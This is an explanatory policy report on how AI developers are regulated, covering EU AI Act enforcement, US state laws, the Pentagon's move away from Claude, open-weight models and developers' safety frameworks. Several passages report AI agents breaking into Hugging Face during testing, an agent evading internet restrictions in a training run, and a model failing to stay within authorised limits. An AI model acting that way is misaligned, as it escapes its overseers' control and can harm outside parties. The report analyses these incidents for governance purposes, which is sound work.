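Biden's 2024 memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and Patel proposed publishing unclassified summaries of those lists. The memorandum has been rescinded, so Congress would probably have to require the lists itself before it could ask agencies to publish summaries of them.

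## What can regulators demand of AI developers?

The European Commission can order developers to give outside testers access to their models, including the weights, and can fine developers that refuse. No American agency has a comparable general power. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the Trump administration wants to override such state laws.

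### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a 2024 European Union law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists basic duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

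Developers of the most capable models have heavier duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

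A voluntary code of practice gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must find its own way to show that it meets the same legal duties as the others.

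### From a question to a recall

If the European Commission's AI Office suspected that a model on sale in Europe helped with cyberattacks far more readily than its developer claimed, it would probably begin by requesting information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to state what it wants, why, and by when. The developer must answer, and the Commission can fine it for a false or incomplete reply.

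If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how such tests work. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code, access to the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do, since the logs could reveal what the Commission is looking for. Outside experts may run the tests, but the Commission must first consider any contracts those experts have had with AI companies in the previous year.

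If the tests confirm the suspicion, the Commission can use *Article 93* to require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead promise its own remedy, such as a stronger classifier, and the Commission can make that promise binding.

All this could take months, so the July regulation also provides for emergency orders. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the articles on investigations and fines do not mention emergency measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. To issue an order, it would have to identify an apparent breach of a published law, which the US Commerce Department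 did not do when it took Fable 5 offline by letter in June.

### The size of a fine

*Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €200 million could pay up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

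Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover helps fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, the cap during the second year is €150 million, less than 1% of that year's turnover.

These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

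### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, Brussels had to negotiate for access to American models (Bertuzzi 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By 26 August, a Commission spokesman had said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

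Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

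The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could cause confusion. When the AI Office investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, a company is free to ignore a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category of simple requests and says that the developer "shall supply" the information.

The Commission sharpened its language after agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. On 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. The Commission was also building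 secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

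The incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The European Commission says that research and development before a model's release fall outside the Act. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. The Commission's case would be fairly strong if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe, and much weaker if nobody outside the company had used it.

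By late November the Commission had announced no fine or recall. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, penalties. Its signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Three months is not long for such an investigation, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

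American pressure may also affect what the Commission does next. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### Military and national security uses

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion on the grounds that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the better framework for military uses.

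If a European army buys a tool that uses Claude to recommend targets, the AI Office cannot ask how often the tool mistakes civilians for soldiers or whether officers have time to check its recommendations. It can still ask Anthropic how the company secures the weights of the Claude model it sells to the European public, because the military exclusion covers AI systems, not general-purpose models. A version built only for military and intelligence agencies would be harder to regulate, since Anthropic could argue that it never put that version on the ordinary market.

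The word "exclusively" keeps some products inside the Act. If the army's supplier also sells its tool to police forces for finding burglars, the police version has to comply. But according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, agencies will struggle to separate national security from public security, and a future court ruling might narrow the exclusion. A domestic intelligence service and a counter-terrorism police unit might use the same software to look for the same suspect, and the Act would cover only the police.

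The exclusion means that the world's most extensive AI law barely applies to the uses that caused the disputes between Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law written specifically for frontier developers. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and later amended it to resemble California's law more closely.

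| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Large frontier developers, with similar thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish safety protocols and follow them |
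| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both laws depend heavily on what developers say about themselves. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the company for not publishing or not following it. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Neither state can test a model or block its release.

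California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not require a report unless the agents had deceived the company in that way. The European duty to report "serious incidents" would probably cover more.

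The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The New York legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That bill would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the weaker version after technology companies objected.

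Even so, the laws can change what a developer does. Before SB 53, a company that quietly dropped a safety test broke a promise to the public. Now the company also breaks the law if the test is in its published framework, and an employee who reports this has legal protection.

### The attempt to override the states

The Trump administration argues that a developer should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that one strict state could slow the whole country. This concern is reasonable because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. But so far, the main federal proposals would do more to remove state rules than to replace them with national ones.

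In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn, but failed to get an override of state laws into the annual defence act. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and called for a draft federal law to override them. The White House sent Congress recommendations for such a law in March 2026.

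By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. A general override would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Supporters could still attach an override to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, or offer national safety rules in exchange for one. Some Democrats might accept that trade if the national rules were at least as strict as California's.

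An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because the Constitution gives that effect to federal laws and treaties, not to a president's instructions. The Justice Department must therefore convince a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution. It could argue that California is regulating commerce in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set conditions for pork sold in the state, although farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

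Developers may have a stronger argument on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that the duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. California could answer that a report on whether a product can help build a weapon is closer to a safety label than to a political opinion. Developers have to comply with the laws unless a court blocks them.

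### The Federal Trade Commission

An existing federal consumer protection law also applies to AI companies. On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a developer told customers that its safeguards blocked hacking requests while its own tests showed that the safeguards often failed, the FTC could call this deceptive. It might call a break-in by badly contained AI agents unfair if it caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

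These powers deal mostly with harm that has already happened. The FTC has no authority to approve models before release, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it seeks an order governing the company's conduct and can ask for penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy practices in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

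An inquiry does not mean a company has broken the law, and the agency may close it without a public finding. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so a developer could face an investigator who is helping to coordinate the administration's AI policy.

### Staff, access and speed

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen had earlier given parliament similar totals and said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that policymakers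 and AI experts doubt whether the office has enough staff for its growing duties.

| Regulator | Staff and expertise | Access to models | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, including 72 in the two main enforcement teams, plus a panel of 60 experts | Can demand weights and employee-level access | First requests three weeks after its powers began; emergency orders possible |
| California | Existing emergency and legal staff, with no dedicated AI regulator | None, beyond what developers report | Learns of incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
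| New York | New office in the financial regulator | None, beyond what developers report | Learns of incidents within 72 hours |
| FTC | A little over a thousand people, for all consumer protection and competition work | Can demand documents and testimony | Investigations often take a year or more |

The AI Office clearly has the strongest formal powers of the four, but its 72 people must watch dozens of companies, several of which employ thousands. Touzet advises concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems sensible because a flaw in one of those models can affect millions of users. The risk is that a smaller developer might reach a dangerous capability while the office is watching the others.

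Even a well-staffed regulator depends on what developers notice and report. Virkkunen's complaint about learning of incidents from newspapers suggests that the Commission has the authority it needs but still lacks the information. The open letter similarly objects that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission's test facilities could change that if it finishes them and hires people who can use them.

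### Do rules lag behind, or protect the largest firms?

Critics say regulation cannot keep up with companies that release a new model every few months. Between the first European requests in August and the end of November, Anthropic released two new versions of Fable. A detailed rule about one model's weaknesses would be out of date before officials finished consulting on it.

The main duties in these laws are less vulnerable to this problem. A duty to assess a model's risks applies to each new model without anyone rewriting the law. But enforcement falls behind, because the Commission may still be studying answers about one model when customers have moved to the next. More staff and routine access to models would help the Commission keep up, but weaker rules would not.

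A second criticism is that rules protect the companies that can afford to follow them. If compliance costs €2 million a year, it takes 0.01% of turnover from a developer with €20 billion and 1% from one with €200 million. California and New York reduce the burden on smaller developers by reserving their main duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up with almost no sales could train a model as capable as Mythos and be exempt from most of both laws.

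Large developers would like a bigger role in writing the standards. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to prevent a "race to the bottom". Their engineers know more about current models than most officials, but the companies could write standards that suit their own products, and a competitor that disagreed would have little say. A newcomer can at least read the AI Act, whereas the White House has not published its framework.

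The best argument for public law is that companies cannot opt out of it. Meta refused to sign the European code, and more than 30 companies neither published their training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A voluntary system could have done little about any of them. Under the Act, Meta still has to manage its models' risks, and the others have received formal requests backed by possible fines.

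## How do rival suppliers, open-weight models and government-owned computing change the balance?

A developer's refusal constrains a customer only while that developer is hard to replace, because otherwise the customer can switch suppliers. Anthropic was hard to replace in February 2026 but much easier to replace by that autumn. Switching suppliers does not free a customer from the EU's AI Act, which covers every developer that sells in Europe.

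### The price of changing suppliers

A hypothetical agency would get $10 million worth of work a month from an unrestricted AI model, but its supplier forbids uses worth $1 million of that. Accepting the restriction for two years would therefore cost the agency $24 million.

Switching also costs money. The agency loses work while a new model goes through security checks, the new model may be less capable, and the agency has to retrain staff and rewrite software. These invented figures show how the total falls as other suppliers appear:

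| Hypothetical situation | Delay | Lost capability | Retraining and rewriting | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier on the agency's network | 6 months: $60m | $1m a month for 18 months: $18m | $12m | $90m |
| A second supplier has approval | 1 month: $10m | $0.5m a month for 23 months: $11.5m | $6m | $27.5m |
| A third supplier's model already runs there | None | $0.25m a month for 24 months: $6m | $4m | $10m |

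With no other supplier, the agency should accept the restriction, even at three times the cost. With a second supplier, accepting is still the better choice, but only slightly. Once a third supplier's model is running, the agency saves $14 million by leaving.

Most of the $90 million comes from the six months without a model. If the agency can keep the old model running until the new one is ready, it loses only the forbidden uses during that time, and the total falls to $36 million. A supplier that can cut off service at once therefore has far more bargaining power than one that can't. Anthropic did not have the ability to do this with Claude on the classified network.

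Rival suppliers' terms matter as much as their quality, because an agency gains nothing by switching to a supplier that forbids the same uses. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that on the day of Hegseth's deadline, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI and most of the AI field shared Anthropic's red lines. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused too, the department would have had no better supplier to switch to. But Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that all three had already agreed to any lawful use. OpenAI signed its classified-network deal on the night of the deadline. A formal agreement among the companies to refuse might also have broken antitrust law.

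Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer. Their agreement was worth at most $200 million, and CNBC put the company's value at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

In February 2026 the department had almost no alternative to Claude on its classified systems. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* describes Claude as the only model in use there, with Gemini and ChatGPT available only on unclassified systems. xAI had just agreed to supply Grok for classified work, but it was unclear whether Grok could do everything Claude did. A source told Axios that Emil Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth announced the designation, which suggests that the department still wanted Claude.

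In the March memo ordering Claude's removal, the Pentagon offered to consider exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten start-ups backed by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a mid-July letter in which the Air Force told larger contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, the Air Force told them they could wait.

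The department took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

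Several people gave the BBC a different account of the timing, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's article. They said the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Some were former officials who may not have known the latest position, while Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

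Even the October statement may not cover everything. In August the NSA, which is part of the department, was still using Mythos on an "experimental" basis. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)), which does not rule out other uses.

An unnamed official claimed much greater speed, telling the *New York Times* that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This is plausible for a new version of a model from a company the department already uses, because the security approvals and connections may already be in place. It does not show that the department could replace one company's model with another's in four days. The next change of supplier should still be quicker than the last, since the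 department now uses several companies' models. Michael himself said that relying on one company had been a mistake.

### Did the military lose anything?

Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and he was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a model his department was phasing out.

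Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, on which staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

The NSA's case is more informative. Its senior officials argued that finding flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, and the agency kept it. The department seems to have kept the model where it expected losing it to do the most harm. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change of model made analysts better, worse or about the same at ordinary intelligence work. They would need a test that counted the same analysts' errors on the same tasks with both models.

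### A lead of a few months

An open-weight model can also serve as a rival supplier, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

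The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests. But a buyer may not need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

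By limiting its own service, a developer can keep an ability scarce only until open-weight models catch up, which takes months rather than years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Epoch's average lag applied to hacking, an open-weight model of similar skill would have followed in early August. If the true lag is twice as long, it would follow in early December. Epoch's index measures general ability, so hacking skill could spread faster or more slowly. Once such a model is public, its users can run it without classifiers and train it not to refuse requests. Project Glasswing's restrictions are therefore most useful for giving people time to repair software before then.

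Regulators have the same difficulty. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from sale, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. It has more influence before the weights are published. Afterwards, it can still influence the companies that host the model or sell products built on it. The White House gave up the chance to act early by exempting open models from its August framework for reviewing models.

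Open weights help a government that wants to use AI without a supplier's restrictions. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that a government holding the weights controls the model on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it. He is right about this, but Epoch's measurements contradict his claim that open models have matched the frontier.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is a further problem for the Pentagon. In Epoch's data from May, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released the previous August, scored 140.8. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might hide a flaw in Claude, so it is very unlikely to choose targets with a Chinese model.

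### Why buying computers does not supply a model

The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. MeriTalk reports that the money is part of a $350 billion package meant to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's other defence requests into the ordinary budget. If the package is still pending in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, it will need Democratic votes.

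The Pentagon's budget documents include a $29.5 billion plan, the "AI Arsenal", to build data centres secure enough for classified work and fill them with AI chips and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

Owning these computers would make the department less dependent on cloud companies, but it would still need a model to run on them. A frontier developer would have to license a copy of its model to the department, or the department would have to use an open-weight model or train its own.

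Hardware is probably not the main obstacle to training a frontier model. Grogan cites a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei that a single frontier training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026, and the $46 billion request is several times that. The department would also need good training data and a large team of experienced researchers, most of whom work for the companies it wants to be independent of. It would then have to repeat the work every few months to keep up.

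Government-owned computers limit what the department could lose in a dispute. If every developer refused to supply new versions, it could keep running the copies it already had, as far as its licences allowed. Going by Epoch's average, open-weight models would match those copies in about four months and then overtake them.

### Making models replaceable

The department had difficulty removing Claude partly because of the software built around it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes designing military systems so that any model can be replaced. It defines "decision sovereignty" as state control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, which version runs, what the limits on use are, what records exist, and who gives final approval.

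They identify five ways a supplier can weaken that control, even unintentionally. It can build restrictions into the model, change the model's behaviour through an update, withdraw the service, or leave the military unable to see why a model refused a request. Staff may also get used to one product's limits and stop asking for anything beyond them.

In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only produce analysis. For example, an officer might ask the system to find possible missile launchers in satellite photographs. State-owned software labels the photographs with their source and chooses a model. If that model refuses, the software can send the task to another. It then converts the answer into a standard format, applies the military's own rules, and holds the result until an authorised person approves it. It also logs the model, the version and every human decision. They suggest testing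 the whole system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier withdrew or changed its policy.

The paper describes its argument as conceptual and reports no experiment. It also withholds the internal workings of its own system, so nobody else can test it from the paper.

Models may not be interchangeable even when their answers have the same format, though the design assumes they are. One might miss launchers hidden under trees, while another mistakes fuel lorries for launchers. After a switch, an officer who had learned to catch one kind of error would have to learn to catch the other, and the military would have to test the whole system again. The design also assumes that the state can build and maintain the central software. If Palantir does it instead, the department becomes dependent on Palantir. Sending a refused task to another model works only if some supplier's model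 will do it.

Wei and Shu want to protect the state from its suppliers, so their design does not protect anyone the state is watching. If the government owns the rules on refusals, it can loosen them without asking anyone outside. The logs could still help an inspector general investigate a mistaken strike or an improper search.

### Governments without a frontier developer

Most governments depend on decisions made in the United States. A developer may decline to serve them, or Washington may forbid it from doing so, as the June letter on Fable 5 showed. Michael said in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). If the US government used them that way again, foreign customers would lose access because of a dispute they had no part in. Some allies also share intelligence with the United States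 through Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025.

Governments could bargain better by buying together. A developer might ignore a country that provides 0.3% of its revenue, but it would be less likely to ignore 27 countries that together provide 8%. They could demand long notice before the developer withdraws access, or a copy of the model on computers they control.

The EU's purchase of Covid-19 vaccines shows the limits of this approach. The European Commission negotiated for all the member states, yet in early 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than expected. The Commission sued the company, and the EU began requiring permission for vaccine exports. In March Italy used that power to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia, which also had a contract. Most countries are in Australia's position with closed frontier models, because they can sign a contract for access but the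 models are held in another country.

Conditions on market access, such as those in the AI Act, put pressure on developers that want European customers. They don't bind the US government, and a developer that finds them too strict can hold a model back from Europe.

Open-weight models running on domestic computers are the best protection against being cut off, because neither a developer nor the US government can switch them off remotely. But these models are some months behind the leading ones, and the computers usually depend on American technology. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The United States could block the sale of newer chips, though the installed ones would keep working.

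These alternatives also give other governments some influence in Washington. The Trump administration has encouraged exports in the hope that the world will depend on American AI, but the *New York Times* report warns that threats to cut off foreigners could drive Europeans to Chinese models. A health ministry could probably move its translation service to Kimi within weeks, but an air force that shares intelligence with the Americans could not.

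## Can developers bind themselves, and can outside auditors hold them to it?

Much of the safety of any supplier's models that a government chooses depends on rules that the supplier wrote for itself. A developer's safety framework is its published plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI. A framework restrains a developer only if the developer follows it even when that is expensive, or if someone outside can discover a breach and act on it.

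### A threshold, a safeguard and a decision

A framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, lists the safeguards needed for each one, and names the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and release a deadly pathogen. For models that cross it, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around its limits, and protection against theft of the model weights. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is in charge of the policy, decide whether Anthropic has assessed the risk adequately and whether its plans can go ahead. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial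 stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the trust only if its case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be difficult. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher there (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy and kept only a much higher threshold, the ability to make AI progress twice as fast.

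Anthropic has since revised that definition twice and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize". This is believable, because nobody has measured such a thing before. But the company both tests the model and defines the threshold, so it can raise the threshold as its models approach it.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version of 24 February 2026, released on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The Pentagon dispute does not seem to have caused the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing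 for it for about a year.

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while rivals continue may not make anyone safer. If a rival is two months behind and Anthropic pauses for three, the rival could end up a month ahead, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. It gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

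Williams and Freund also explain what was lost when the policy changed. Breaking the old promise would have embarrassed Anthropic, and keeping it by pausing would have warned governments that the danger was serious. Admitting a high risk in a report while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect. They disliked the new policy at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept.

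People disagree about how firm the promise was. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the policy still read as unconditional. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who could not steer towards the Sirens because his sailors had tied him to the mast and refused to untie him. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company can block it.

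Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither promise covers the hardest case, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

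State law only partly fills this gap. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published safety framework, but Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with such laws, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

Anthropic now publishes two things in place of the pledge: a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally, which matters because a model can do damage before its release.

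### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted some of its work in September 2026 although no regulator had ordered it to. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the news agency Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A week later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

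Both decisions were probably expensive, and they count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble, and it was under outside pressure. The European Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall nine days before the September incident. OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart it.

A model that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so OpenAI's caution partly served its commercial interests. A harder test would be a model that works very well for customers and mainly endangers other people. Anthropic faced something closer to that with Mythos Preview in April, and gave it to selected defenders instead of the public.

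### What outside checkers can see, publish and stop

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has wider support than any other plan for outside checking. Trump signed it on 29 September with six technology executives, who lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing all of this.

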